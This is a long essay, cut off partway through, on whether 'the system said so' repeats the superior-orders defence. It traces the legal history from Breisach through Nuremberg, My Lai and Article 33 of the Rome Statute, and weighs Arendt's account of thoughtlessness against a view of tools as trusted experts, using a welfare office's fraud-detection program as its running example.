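# Following Orders and Following Algorithms: Is "The System Said So" a New Obedience Defence?

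## Following orders as a defence, and the appeal to a system's output

A person who pleads superior orders admits to an act that would normally be a crime and asks to escape punishment because a superior commanded it. Soldiers, police officers and officials have made this plea for centuries. Defendants at Nuremberg relied on it so heavily after the Second World War that it is now also called the "Nuremberg defence". People in offices, hospitals and armies have since made a similar plea when they harmed someone by acting on a computer's output, saying that the system decided. Critics say that this is the old excuse again. Assessing that claim requires knowing what the old excuse was, when courts rejected it and when they did not.

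On 16 March 1968, Private First Class Paul Meadlo of the US Army was guarding 30 to 40 old men, women and children in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. His platoon leader, Lieutenant William Calley, told him "You know what to do" and left, according to the appeal judgment in *United States, United States v. William L. Calley, Jr*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Calley soon came back and asked why the people were still alive. Meadlo answered that he had not known Calley meant him to kill them. Calley said he wanted them dead, and the two men opened fire. Meadlo could plead in his defence that his lieutenant had told him to shoot.

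Suppose a fraud-detection program at a welfare agency flags a claimant's file. A benefits officer stops the payment, and the claimant, who has done nothing wrong, cannot pay the rent. When the claimant asks why, the officer answers that the system flagged the case. The flag is an output, which here means anything an automated tool gives its user, whether a score, a recommendation, an instruction or a decision. The officer is the operator, the person who approves, applies or acts on the output. This harm is far less grave than the one the soldier did, but the officer gives the same kind of answer, pointing to an output as the soldier pointed to an order.

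### From Breisach to Leipzig

Histories of the defence usually start with a trial held in 1474 at Breisach, a town on the upper Rhine. Peter von Hagenbach had governed the surrounding territories for Charles the Bold, Duke of Burgundy, until his own mercenaries mutinied and his enemies put him on trial. Twenty-eight judges heard charges of murder, perjury, rape and a plot to kill the citizens of Breisach. His counsel, Hans Irmy, argued that Hagenbach "had no right to question the orders" and that soldiers owe their superiors absolute obedience. According to Gordon's *The Trial of Peter von Hagenbach*, this argument was received so well that the prosecutor moved to withdraw the charges and a second prosecutor had to take over. Irmy then asked for an adjournment so that the Duke could confirm the orders. The judges refused and convicted Hagenbach, who was beheaded the same day.

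Scholars disagree about what that refusal meant. Gordon reads it as a finding that Hagenbach should have known such orders were patently illegal, which would make Breisach the first recorded rejection of the plea. The jurist Cherif Bassiouni thought it shielded the Duke from responsibility. The trial is also a poor model of justice. Hagenbach's captors tortured him repeatedly, including four times in one day, and the prosecution's first six witnesses testified only that they had heard him confess. Some historians see it as a show trial against Burgundian expansion. They add that it wasn't international, because the judges were all subjects of the Holy Roman Empire, and wasn't about war crimes, because there was no war at the time.

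The case became famous only after Georg Schwarzenberger, a jurist who had fled the Nazis, brought it to lawyers' attention in a newspaper article in September 1946, while the Nuremberg judges were deliberating. Gordon still places it in the "pre-history" of international criminal law, which seems about right. The Breisach trial is good evidence that the plea is old, but it only weakly supports the claim that courts had settled against it.

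In 1906 the jurist Lassa Oppenheim wrote that soldiers who commit violations on orders go unpunished because their commanders alone are responsible. In *Guidance orders, coercive orders*, Vallini (2026), a criminal lawyer at the University of Pisa, doubts that this rule ever had a firm basis in national law. The German military code of 1872 was already stricter, since under section 47 a subordinate shared the guilt if he knew that the order concerned a crime.

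That code governed the first modern test of the plea. After the First World War, the Allies left Germany's supreme court in Leipzig to try German suspects. On 4 June 1921 the court acquitted Karl Neumann, a submarine commander who had torpedoed the hospital ship *Dover Castle* on the authority of the German Admiralty. The Admiralty had accused the Allies of using hospital ships for military purposes, and the judges accepted that Neumann believed the sinking to be lawful. The ruling caused anger in Britain. Hansard (1921) records that Sir Gordon Hewart told the House of Commons he understood that "I acted under superior orders" was a good answer to a charge in German law, but no answer in British law.

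Six weeks later the same court rejected the defence. A German submarine had sunk another hospital ship, the *Llandovery Castle*, and its commander, Helmut Patzig, had ordered his crew to fire on the survivors in their lifeboats. Patzig had fled, so the court tried two of his officers, Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt. It convicted both despite the order, holding that it was "perfectly clear to the accused" that killing defenceless people in lifeboats broke the law, in a translation given in *The Great War Atrocity That Changed War Crimes Prosecutions Forever*. The same rule produced an acquittal in the first case and convictions in the second because an officer might honestly believe what his superiors told him about a ship's status, but could not believe that firing on lifeboats was lawful.

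Lawyers still often cite the 1921 *Llandovery Castle* judgment as a founding rejection of the plea of superior orders, although the convictions did not last. Dithmar and Boldt received four years each, and both escaped from custody. Neuner (2014) reports in *When Justice Is Left to the Losers* that in May 1928 another panel of the court, sitting in closed session, quashed the convictions and acquitted both men, who also obtained compensation for their time in detention. Three years later the court applied an amnesty law to Patzig, which left nobody guilty of the lifeboat killings under German law.

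### Nuremberg and My Lai

Dissatisfaction with the Leipzig trials is probably one reason the Allies addressed the plea before the Nuremberg trials began. Under Article 8 of the 1945 Nuremberg Charter, an order from a government or a superior did not free a defendant from responsibility, though the judges could consider it as grounds for a lighter sentence. Wilhelm Keitel and Alfred Jodl, two of Hitler's most senior officers, still argued that their role was to obey, and the tribunal convicted them. The court that tried Adolf Eichmann in Jerusalem in 1961 also rejected the defence.

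The Nuremberg judges also complicated the rule by suggesting that what counts is whether a moral choice was possible. In 1950 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, wrote this into Principle IV of its Nuremberg Principles, which says that an order does not relieve a person of responsibility "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". Vallini calls the judges' remark fleeting and ambiguous, and takes it to be about duress, meaning a serious threat that leaves a person no reasonable choice but to do the act. The words could have a wider meaning, since a soldier whose training has left no room for reflection may have little choice even though he is under no threat.

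After Nuremberg, Sisk (2025) notes in *How a Nazi trial ended the just-following-orders defense for US troops*, US military policy gave troops a duty to disobey orders that "a man of ordinary sense and understanding would know to be illegal". In the best-known test of this wording, a court-martial convicted Lieutenant Calley of the premeditated murder of 22 villagers at My Lai. Calley testified that his captain, Ernest Medina, had told the company to kill every living thing in the village, which Medina denied.

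The trial judge told the members of the court that any order to kill unresisting people in the soldiers' custody was illegal, whoever gave it. To convict Calley, they also had to find either that he knew the order was illegal or that a man of ordinary sense and understanding would have known it in the circumstances. The judge granted that armies depend on obedience, but said that a soldier must respond "not as a machine, but as a person".

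Calley's lawyers argued on appeal for a more lenient test, under which a soldier would be liable only if a person of "the commonest understanding" would see that the order was illegal. The US Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in *United States v. Calley* in December 1973. It accepted that soldiers in combat cannot be expected to make refined legal judgements, and that guessing wrong on a disputed point should not be a crime. But the illegality of killing captives was not in dispute, so Calley would have failed either test. Chief Judge Darden objected that the existing test was too strict for combat, because it allowed the serious punishment of people whose training inclined them not to challenge a superior, and of people who lacked ordinary sense and understanding.

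Darden's worry is real, since an objective test can convict someone who honestly did not see that an order was unlawful. It has less force at My Lai, because other soldiers with the same training, in the same place, could tell. At the irrigation ditch where Calley and Meadlo shot a second group of villagers, Private First Class James Dursi refused Calley's order to fire, and another soldier, Robert Maples, would not hand over his machine gun.

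### Article 33 of the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), brought back a narrow form of the defence. The starting point of Article 33 is that an order does not relieve the person who carries it out, whether a military or a civilian superior gave it. There is an exception if three conditions hold together:

- the person had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior in question;
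- the person did not know that the order was unlawful;
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the exception is mainly available to people accused of war crimes.

The ICC clarified parts of the defence in June 2024, in its judgment on Al Hassan, a member of the Islamic police in Timbuktu. An order is manifestly unlawful if its illegality is "obvious and self-evident to a reasonable person in the circumstances". Orders include a superior's explicit or implied demands, oral or written, to a person or a group. A civilian hierarchy can count only if it resembles a military one, which an ordinary welfare office presumably does not. The court also suggested that the defence covers people who commit a crime but not those who merely contribute to it. Vallini finds this paradoxical, and it is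 hard to disagree, since a soldier who drove another to a shooting could not plead orders even though the one who fired could.

The defence of following orders requires a real hierarchy. For comparison, Vallini cites a 2023 Italian case about the captain of a civilian ship, the *Asso 28*, who had rescued 101 people from a makeshift boat. Instead of contacting the competent authorities, he obeyed a self-styled Libyan customs officer and took the people into Libyan waters to hand them over to the coastguard. The man was not the captain's superior in any chain of command, so the captain's obedience did not save him from conviction.

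Paola Gaeta, a scholar of international criminal law, objected in 1999 that the exception in Article 33 departs from customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. In her view, custom imposes absolute liability for international crimes, so an order can never excuse them, and the question of whether an order was manifestly illegal belongs to national law. The major texts support her view. The Nuremberg and Tokyo charters, the Allied law for the later trials of Nazi officials, and the statutes of the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda all rule out the defence and allow orders to be considered only at sentencing. If Gaeta is right, the treaty gives some people accused of war crimes a defence they would not have had in 1946.

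Vallini replies that the law was less strict than the texts suggest. Those tribunals mostly tried senior men for atrocities that no one could mistake for lawful acts, so refusing the defence outright changed little. Nuremberg prosecutors treated the refusal as a restatement of the older rule about manifestly criminal orders. At the trial of the leaders of the Einsatzgruppen, the Nazi mobile killing units, the prosecution conceded that a subordinate may normally assume that orders are lawful and need not research their background, except when an order is criminal on its face. In 1948, under one of the strict texts, American judges in effect cleared a group of German generals of using prisoners of war to build fortifications, because the law on that point was unclear and the order was therefore not manifestly criminal.

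The stronger part of the case for Article 33 is an argument from principle. Criminal law punishes personal fault, so a court must ask whether it could fairly expect the person to act differently. Armies also cannot function if soldiers treat every order as open to debate. No army could teach a rule that made disobedience the norm, and Vallini expects that armies would reject it. The difficulty arises with war crimes, because killing is routine in war and deciding whether a particular attack was excessive can take sophisticated judgement. A frightened private with ten seconds and little schooling may be unable to make that judgement. On this view, Article 33 balances discipline against personal fault. It gives the benefit of the doubt to the lowest ranks and almost never to senior officers, and it excludes anyone who knew the order was unlawful.

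On the question of custom, the texts support Gaeta, while the reasoning in the trials supports Vallini. The deciding case would be a junior soldier given an order of doubtful legality. Courts have rarely had to judge one, so the evidence doesn't support a confident claim about what custom required in such a case.

### Justification and excuse

A defendant can be acquitted because the act was justified or because it was excused. A justified act is lawful because it protected something more important than what it harmed, as when a firefighter breaks down a door to reach a child. An excused act is still wrong, but the person is spared blame or punishment because a normally law-abiding person in the same position would also have given in to the pressure.

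International criminal law treats superior orders as at most an excuse, which leaves the act unlawful. Vallini explains why by considering what would follow if an order made the act lawful. A woman who killed a soldier while he was carrying out an order to rape her would be guilty of murder, since there is no right of self-defence against a lawful act. She could not claim compensation, and prosecutors would struggle to convict the commander for ordering a lawful act. A state that declared its own criminal orders lawful would also be admitting that it was a criminal organisation, which even the worst regimes have avoided doing. Some German scholars accept that an order can justify a minor offence, for the sake of quick and coordinated action, but none of them extends this to serious crimes.

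"The system flagged it" can be a justification or an excuse, and people who say it do not always make clear which they mean. The benefits officer may mean that the program is more accurate than any caseworker, so stopping the payment was right. This justification fails if the decision was wrong. Or the officer may mean that the decision was wrong but that anyone in the same position would have made it. This excuse would protect only the officer. The agency would still owe the claimant the money, and whoever chose the program or set its rules could still be held responsible.

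### Three ways an order can excuse

The most complete excuse is a mistake of fact. Vallini gives the example of a pilot who bombs a site because his superior tells him it is a depot for missile launchers. The site is full of civilians, whom the pilot had no means of seeing. He lacks the intent that the crime requires, because he did not know he was bombing civilians. He escapes liability for an international crime even if more care would have revealed the error, since this branch of law does not punish subordinates for negligence. If he suspected the truth and went ahead anyway, he consciously accepted the risk, which criminal lawyers call *dolus eventualis*. That can be enough for guilt, though not under the Rome Statute.

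The order only helps the pilot prove what he believed, and he would have the same defence if he had misread a map. Vallini thinks such cases are rare, because commanders issue orders to tell people what to do and seldom to mislead them. This may not be true of software, because many of its outputs are claims about facts.

A mistake of law is far more common. The soldier knows what he is doing but believes it is permitted, often because the order presents it as a duty. Courts are much less forgiving of this mistake, because ignorance of the criminal law is generally no excuse and international criminal law exists to counteract orders that make crimes look lawful. Article 33 makes a limited exception for subordinates whose mistake was not obvious.

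Some mistakes fall between these two. In February 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Gerhard Grumpelt, a German naval officer who had sunk two submarines after his country had agreed to hand them over. He said that he had an order to scuttle them and that nobody had told him the terms of the surrender. His error concerned a legal document, but he could not know that he was breaking its terms without knowing what they were. Vallini has no doubt that the judges would have acquitted him if they had believed his account.

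Duress requires no mistake. The person knows that the act is a crime and commits it because of a threat, such as death or harm to relatives. The Rome Statute deals with duress in a separate article because the threat, rather than the order, excuses the act. In a 1997 dissent, Antonio Cassese, a judge at the Yugoslavia tribunal, explained that a subordinate must refuse a manifestly illegal order. If the superior then repeats it with a threat to life or limb, the subordinate may plead duress, and the order itself no longer matters. The ordinary and proportionate penalty for insubordination does not count as such a threat. International courts have almost always rejected the plea on the facts or the law.

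### Guidance orders and coercive orders

These categories classify defendants after the event. Vallini also asks how an order affects the person who receives it, and distinguishes two functions that most orders serve at once.

A guidance order persuades the soldier. In battle, the rule against killing gives him little help, because killing is part of his job and he has to decide when and whom to kill. The order gives him a precise instruction, addressed to him, from someone who appears to have the authority to give it. Obeying is a relief because he is doing what his group does and can leave the responsibility with his superior. He may also come to believe that the act serves a greater good, especially if his superiors describe it in euphemisms. The order is more persuasive when it fits the laws and habits he sees around him.

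An order can coerce a soldier through a threat that he consciously weighs, or through drill. Long repetition, close monitoring and the suppression of individuality train him to act before he can think about whether the order is legal. Vallini calls this instinctive obedience, and regards it as the one thing that makes superior orders a defence in its own right, because a reflex is neither a false belief nor a fear. In real cases, it overlaps with both. The background threat of discipline helps to build the reflex, and someone who obeys by reflex rarely stops to ask whether the order is lawful. Vallini admits that a court will find it very hard to say which motive prevailed, and that the soldier may not know either.

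Instinctive obedience needs limits as an excuse. In 1948 a military court in Rome tried Herbert Kappler, the German officer behind the Fosse Ardeatine massacre. The judges wrote that his organisation's extreme discipline had given him a habit of prompt obedience, and that they could not be certain he had knowingly obeyed an unlawful order. Vallini, who takes instinctive obedience seriously, calls the argument entirely untenable in that case because the crime was so gross. The excuse always fails if the person knew the order was unlawful, or if anyone would have seen that it was.

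These limits help explain the conditions of Article 33. The legal obligation to obey identifies people subject to coercive orders. The requirement that the person did not know the order was unlawful identifies people misled by a guidance order. The bar on manifestly unlawful orders excludes cases where neither kind of influence is enough for a defence.

### Three kinds of tool

The benefits officer's plea depends partly on what the program leaves the officer to do. Suppose the agency could install three versions. The first advises the officer by showing a risk score next to the claimant's name, and the officer reads the file and decides. The second acts after approval. It prepares the decision and a letter to the claimant, and sends both when the officer clicks a button. The third acts unless stopped, suspending the payment at midnight if the officer hasn't overridden it by then.

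It is not obvious which part of an order each version resembles. A score doesn't command the officer to do anything, but it may offer the comfort of a guidance order, which gives a clear answer in a hard case from a source with some authority. Or it may be closer to the intelligence report that a commander reads before giving an order. The version that needs approval presents the officer with a finished decision. After a thousand clicks, approval may be as automatic as a drilled response, but the decision still takes effect only if the officer clicks. When the program acts unless stopped, the officer has nothing to carry out, unlike someone following an ordinary order. The officer would instead have to excuse a failure to step in.

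It can also be hard to tell where the order comes from. At My Lai, one man supplied both the guidance and the pressure. In the welfare office, the guidance may come from the software and the pressure from a manager who expects staff to follow it, so an officer who says "the system flagged it" could be referring to either.

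## The view that blaming the algorithm repeats the obedience defence

Some critics would reply that it hardly matters whether the benefits officer means the software or the manager. The officer had to decide whether to stop this claimant's payment, but talks as if the decision had already been made. A soldier who answers that he had orders does the same. For these critics, the fault lies in how both speakers account for themselves, so a risk score need not resemble a command. The idea owes most to Hannah Arendt, a German-born Jewish political theorist who reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann.

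### Eichmann and thoughtlessness

Eichmann was an SS lieutenant colonel who organised the transports to the Nazi death camps. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, he said he had never hated Jews and that almost anyone could have taken his place. His defence called him a "tiny cog" in the machinery of the Final Solution, while the prosecution called him a perverted sadist and the motor of the whole enterprise. Arendt (1963), in *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, rejected both descriptions, though she had no doubt he was guilty and should hang.

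Arendt thought Eichmann had no motive beyond a diligent interest in his own promotion. He poured out his heart to the policeman who interrogated him for months, a German Jew, about why he had never risen above lieutenant colonel. Beneath the gallows he could think only of phrases he had heard at funerals. He was not stupid, and he knew in principle what happened to the people he deported. Arendt put his crimes down to "sheer thoughtlessness". She called such evil banal because she could find nothing deep or demonic behind it, not because she thought it was commonplace or did little harm.

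The philosopher Christoph Menke, in an essay excerpted by Public Seminar, explains thoughtlessness as an inability to consider one's actions in light of an alternative or from anyone else's position. Eichmann's directives said that "unnecessary hardships are to be avoided". When a police interrogator suggested that these words sounded ironic when applied to people on their way to certain death, Eichmann did not understand him.

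Arendt told that story in a 1964 lecture, *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, in which she also asked what set apart the few Germans who had refused to take part. She thought they had asked themselves whether they could live with themselves afterwards, and did not think they had better rules than their neighbours. Arendt called this silent conversation with oneself thinking, and believed that it takes neither education nor unusual intelligence. In her experience, respectable people with firm moral codes gave way first, because they exchanged one code for another. She gave no figures for these observations.

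Arendt distrusted rules, including the legal test for unlawful orders. Israeli soldiers had massacred the inhabitants of the Arab village of Kafr Qasim who were outside during a curfew they didn't know about. The military court that tried the soldiers said that manifest unlawfulness should fly over an order "like a black flag". Arendt objected that this test assumes a lawful system in which the criminal order stands out. Under Hitler, killing was the rule, and the order that stood out was Himmler's instruction in 1944 to stop the deportations. Someone who checked only whether an order was regular would have obeyed all the others, as she thought Eichmann had. A benefits officer who checks only that an algorithm's flag came through the proper channel is in a similar position, because a mistaken flag arrives in the same format as a correct one.

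### The cog and the supporter

Arendt accepted part of the plea that Eichmann was a cog. A description of how a bureaucracy works has to treat its staff as replaceable, and in that sense somebody else would have done his job. But a court tries a person, so if the defendant says that the system did it, the court can ask why he became a cog in such a system, or why he remained one. Arendt compared the plea to a criminal pointing to the crime statistics and saying that somebody had to commit that day's offences. She thought a court could consider the system as a circumstance, as it considers a thief's poverty, without excusing the crime.

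A defendant who wants to shift the blame must therefore name other people, who may be tried with him. Bureaucracy makes this difficult because its officials routinely pass responsibility along. Arendt called bureaucracy "the rule of nobody" and thought it perhaps the cruellest form of government for that reason. The software plea looks worse than the soldier's here, because an officer who says that the system flagged the case has named no one. Private Meadlo, who shot villagers at My Lai, could at least name Lieutenant Calley.

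She also attacked the word "obedience", writing that "An adult consents where a child obeys." A child who refuses to cooperate is helpless, but when enough adults refuse, the leader is helpless, because nobody can carry out a large enterprise alone. She therefore argued that what adults call obedience is support, and that Eichmann and others like him should be asked, "Why did you support?"

Arendt's argument that obedience amounts to support is convincing for officials in a programme of mass murder, but less so for staff in a welfare office. Eichmann's enterprise was criminal in its purpose, so helping to run it was wrong whatever he felt about any single deportation train. A benefits agency exists to pay people, and an officer who helps to run it supports something mostly good without necessarily supporting each mistake it makes. To be fair to the officer, a critic has to narrow Arendt's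 question from why the officer supported the agency to why the officer supported stopping a particular payment.

### From officials to algorithms

In 1963 Arendt feared that automation would make large numbers of people superfluous as workers. Later writers have applied her account of officials to the software that officials use.

Those who hold this view first have to separate the obedience defence from the Nazi state. Heidelberg (2026), in *Obeying Nobody*, does this through the sociologist Max Weber, who saw impersonality as the special virtue of bureaucracy. An impersonal official follows the procedure whoever the file concerns. Heidelberg argues that following procedure in this way displaces judgement, and that this is both the condition Arendt described and the ordinary state of modern administration, where "thoughtlessness is the design". In Heidelberg's account, algorithmic governance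 completes the process by moving the decision beyond human thought altogether.

The argument underrates impersonality, which also protects claimants from officers who would favour their friends. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) views the same history more favourably, and holds that AI should ideally just continue the rationalisation that earlier digital systems brought to public services. If the thoughtlessness is designed, much of the blame would also seem to belong to the designers.

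Jun and Lee (2026) make the comparison with totalitarianism most directly. In *Algorithmic Governance and the Banality of Evil*, they argue that algorithmic governance reproduces specific features of totalitarian logic, each of which can be found in the benefits office. In their account, it displaces personal judgement, as when the officer accepts the flag without reading the file. It diffuses moral responsibility across the developer who wrote the program, the manager who bought it and the officer who clicked, so that none of them feels that they stopped anyone's rent money. It also reduces people to functional categories, so that the claimant becomes a high-risk case.

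Jun and Lee think totalitarian states achieved these effects through ideological terror, while technocracies achieve them through procedural rationality and epistemic authority, the standing of a source that people believe knows better than they do. In Vallini's terms, the output guides the officer but hardly coerces. An officer who has little to fear therefore has a poor claim to have acted under duress. But an officer who had good reason to think the program reliable has a better claim to an honest mistake than someone who obeyed out of fear.

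The parallel is also structural, so it cannot establish how often officers stop thinking. Longo (2025), in *Algorithmically mediated judgment*, uses Arendt to argue that algorithms shape the relations with the world in which people form their judgements, contrary to the common view that they eliminate human judgement. Longo is writing about social media, but if the same holds in an office, the officer did judge, but was influenced by a score. That would make thoughtlessness a weaker diagnosis, but it would also strengthen the case against the excuse, because the officer could no longer say that the judgement was made elsewhere.

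Lisa Herzog's *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) describes judgement in Arendt's sense as attending to a particular case and considering how other people would see it. Herzog contrasts this with a spam filter, which sorts messages by the frequency of words such as "click" and "guarantee", regardless of what the messages mean, and is still right fairly often. Herzog's worry would remain even if engineers removed every bias from such tools, because it concerns what people stop doing together when software takes over their decisions. A benefits officer can picture the claimant's month without rent money, ring the claimant and ask about an odd entry in the file, while a scoring program does none of this unless somebody builds a step for it.

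Other writers suspect that the plea is convenient. Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023) compares AI to the consulting firms that businesses hire to justify conduct that would otherwise look unethical, because both offer plausible deniability. The article quotes the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, who in 2018 defined "moral outsourcing" as talking about AI as if it were human in order to shift blame onto it, and pointed out that people don't call toasters racist.

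### Answering for a decision in war

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues that responsibility for military AI stays with people. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, she starts from the Latin roots of "responsibility", which mean to pledge in return. In her view, being responsible means answering someone who addresses you. Responsibility is therefore a relation between persons, and it requires those who use force to regard the people they harm as human beings rather than data points.

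Schwarz complains that debate among scholars and officials has drifted towards questions that a technical process can settle, such as how to make a weapon comply with the laws of war or how to build responsibility into its design. She thinks these questions are important but insufficient, because lawful conduct is not always ethical. She wants militaries to ask whether their current conduct is likely to lead to a more violent future. In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz (2025) had already written that ethics had taken "a leave of absence" from armed forces saturated with AI, and that public life might follow.

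*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly distinguishes following rules from exercising judgement, and warns against confusing traceability with accountability. In the benefits office, for example, the log may record that the officer clicked "approve" at 10.14 and what score was on the screen. Anyone can then trace the decision, but the claimant who asked a person why the money had stopped still has no answer.

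Schwarz gives a good reason to think that whoever answers must be human, but this doesn't establish that it must be the operator. The right person to answer the claimant might be the official who chose the score at which payments stop, and the right person to answer a grieving family might be the commander who decided to use the weapon.

### The argument in steps

Put as a series of premises, the view runs as follows:

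1. The operator contributed to the harm by approving, applying or letting stand an output.
2. The operator had a judgement to make about whether to act on that output in this case.
3. An output can inform that judgement, but a tool cannot make it on the operator's behalf or answer for it.
4. An operator who offers "the system said so" as a complete answer treats the judgement as already made.
5. A subordinate who offers "I had orders" as a complete answer does the same with a superior's judgement.
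6. So the two pleas share a fault. Each reports where a decision came from and leaves out why the speaker acted on it.

Premise 3 is fairly secure. Buddeberg argues in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI* that AI systems cannot bear responsibility, partly because they cannot act according to reasons, yet can seem to be the authority behind a decision. Someone might dispute the point about reasons as the systems improve, but a claimant still could not hold a program to account.

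The argument depends most on premise 2, which is not always true. It holds for an officer who sees a score, reads the file and decides. It is less certain for an officer who approves finished decisions all day, and if the program stops payments at midnight, the only judgement left may be whether to look at the list. Young, Bullock and Lecy report that public administration research has documented discretion shifting from front-line officials to the systems around them, and that AI is accelerating this shift. An officer who never had any discretion and says "the system decided" may be accurately describing how the office works.

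A critic could turn to an earlier choice, as Arendt did, and ask why the officer keeps the job. That seems too harsh for most offices, where the work does more good than harm and the officer also needs the income. A better reply is that the officer usually still has some room for judgement. Even an officer with no power to override the system can often notice that a case looks wrong and tell somebody. The charge then covers only what the officer could in fact see and do, which the critic has to establish.

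The argument is also compatible with relying on a tool. Suppose the officer says, "I knew what the program was good at, I had no reason to doubt it here, and I went by it." That officer has made the judgement and is giving an account of it. The account may be bad, but it does not have the fault described in premise 4.

### If Arendt misread Eichmann

Several historians think that Eichmann was nothing like the man in Arendt's book. In a 2004 biography, the British historian David Cesarani argued that Eichmann was strongly antisemitic and that this drove his work. Cesarani also complained that Arendt attended only a few days of Eichmann's testimony and missed the sessions in which he was most forceful. Arendt said openly that her main source was the transcript, which weakens this complaint, but a transcript is a poor guide to a man's manner.

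The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth challenged Arendt's account of Eichmann more seriously in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, which draws on papers and recorded conversations from Eichmann's years in hiding in Argentina. He told other old Nazis there that he had not merely received orders, and that he wished the killing had been complete. Richard Wolin argues in *The Banality of Evil* (2014) that her evidence shows Eichmann was only playing a dull functionary at his trial. Wolin adds that Arendt had made up her mind early. In December 1960, four months before the trial began, she wrote to the philosopher Karl Jaspers that she looked forward to studying Eichmann "in all his bizarre vacuousness".

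Eichmann was a habitual braggart, as *Eichmann in Jerusalem* had already noted, and he may have exaggerated his zeal when talking to admirers in Argentina, just as he played it down before his judges. Even so, the historians have the stronger case about Eichmann himself, because a man who defended genocide at length when nobody required him to cannot be someone who "never realized what he was doing".

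Much of the view survives this. The reply to the cog plea does not depend on motive, and neither does the claim that obedience amounts to support. A court can ask a fanatic why he took part as easily as it can ask a careerist. But Arendt loses her chief example of thoughtlessness, so anyone who thinks thoughtless perpetrators exist has to find them elsewhere. Arendt pointed to the many Germans who did not believe in the regime's late crimes but were willing to commit them. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are the usual evidence that ordinary people can behave in this way. The benefits officer seems a likelier example than Eichmann, since few people take such a job out of hatred for claimants.

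Using Eichmann as a type also goes against part of what Arendt wrote. She objected to looking for an "Eichmann in every one of us", because a trial that treats the defendant as a symbol stops being about what he did. But in the same book she said that the trouble with him was that "so many were like him". The writers who apply her work to software rely on this second remark, which seems to be in some tension with the first.

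If the historians are right that Eichmann was putting on an act, then he used the most famous plea of mere obedience to hide his belief in what he was doing. An officer who wanted to remove a claimant could likewise say "the system flagged it" to hide that motive, and the fault would then be dishonesty. A listener cannot tell from the words alone whether the speaker failed to think or is hiding what they concluded.

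Suppose instead that Arendt described a real type accurately. Menke points out that this makes blame difficult. The law treats a defendant as either a normal person who can judge his own acts or an abnormal one who should not be tried. Eichmann, on Arendt's account, was normal and could not judge. If an officer has truly lost the ability to question a flag, it is not obvious that anyone can blame the officer for failing to question it. The best answer is probably Arendt's own view that anybody can think, clever or not. On that view, the thoughtless officer has the capacity to think but isn't using it, and it is fair to blame someone for that. It is harder to blame a person whom years of routine have left unable to use that capacity, and who resembles Vallini's soldier who obeys by reflex.

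### The charge of trivialisation

Many people will find it offensive to mention a benefits office and the Holocaust in the same argument. The comparison may make genocide look like bad administration. Wolin similarly objects that Arendt's whole approach replaces the persecution of Jews with abstractions such as "bureaucracy" and "mass society" until the hatred of Jews almost disappears. The comparison can also be unfair to a clerk who made a mistake, because it likens the clerk to a mass murderer.

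Writers who draw the comparison usually add a disclaimer. Jun and Lee state that they are not suggesting moral equivalence. Carnegie Council's article says that AI systems "are not analogous to gas chambers" and that its authors do not wish to trivialise Nazism. It then undermines this disclaimer by describing well-meaning people in the technology industry whose banality is "slowly being transformed into radical evil". Arendt used the term "radical evil" for the Nazi idea that some human beings are superfluous.

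The sounder reply is that the claim concerns the form of the excuse, not the scale of the wrong. A shop assistant who takes ten pounds from the till and a banker who embezzles millions may both say they meant to pay it back. The excuse fails for the same reason in both cases, and pointing this out does not imply that the two thefts are equally serious. How much blame the benefits officer deserves is a separate question, which depends on the harm, what the officer knew and how much care the decision required.

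That reply is sound, but scale is not the only difference. Arendt insisted that genocide differs from murder in kind, not just in size. For her, the moral point was that the law had required people to kill the innocent, not how many died. Nobody ordered the benefits office to harm innocent claimants. Under its rules, eligible people should be paid, and the officer who stopped the payment unknowingly acted against the purpose of those rules.

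For this reason, Eichmann is a poor example for critics who want to persuade an operator. Karl Neumann, whom the Leipzig court acquitted over the sinking of the *Dover Castle*, is a much closer match, because he had some reason to trust what the Admiralty told him and little means of checking it.

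## The view that relying on a tool is like trusting an expert

Neumann trusted a source that seemed to know more than he did, and his case also suggests a defence of the benefits officer. People trust a radiologist about a scan or a surveyor about a roof in the same way, and nobody calls that obedience. On this view, the officer who relies on a fraud flag is trusting an expert, so the comparison with superior orders is mistaken.

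The argument rests on a difference between orders and outputs. Someone who gives an order claims a right to be obeyed, while a program's output is evidence about the facts. When Calley told Meadlo to shoot the villagers, Meadlo learned nothing about whether they were dangerous. An officer who sees a flag learns something about the claimant's file, provided the program is any good. The soldier therefore pleads that he had to act, while the officer pleads that there was good reason to believe the claimant was cheating, which is the kind of reason people normally act on.

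### Authority over action and authority over belief

Philosophers make the same distinction between practical and theoretical authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives a doctor's diagnosis as an example of the theoretical kind, because it is a reason to believe something. A practical authority gives people reasons to act. Drivers have a duty to keep to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour because the legislature set it, even on a road where 60 would be safe. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff said that obedience means doing what someone tells you to do because he tells you to do it.

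Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another person's. His answer, which he called the service conception, has dominated the subject since the 1980s. It has three parts:

- An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
- A directive replaces those reasons. People who accept it do not add it to their own view of the matter and weigh the total.
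- One person normally has authority over another if the second would probably act better, by the reasons that already apply to them, by treating the first person's directives as binding than by working things out alone.

With taxation, for example, a citizen already has reason to pay a fair share towards roads and hospitals, but cannot work out what that share is or make sure that others pay theirs. A competent tax office can do both. The citizen therefore does better by paying the office's bill than by working out their own figure, and would lose that benefit by averaging the two. Raz's test also limits authority to the people and subjects for which following it works better than deciding for oneself, so he doubted that any state has all the authority it claims.

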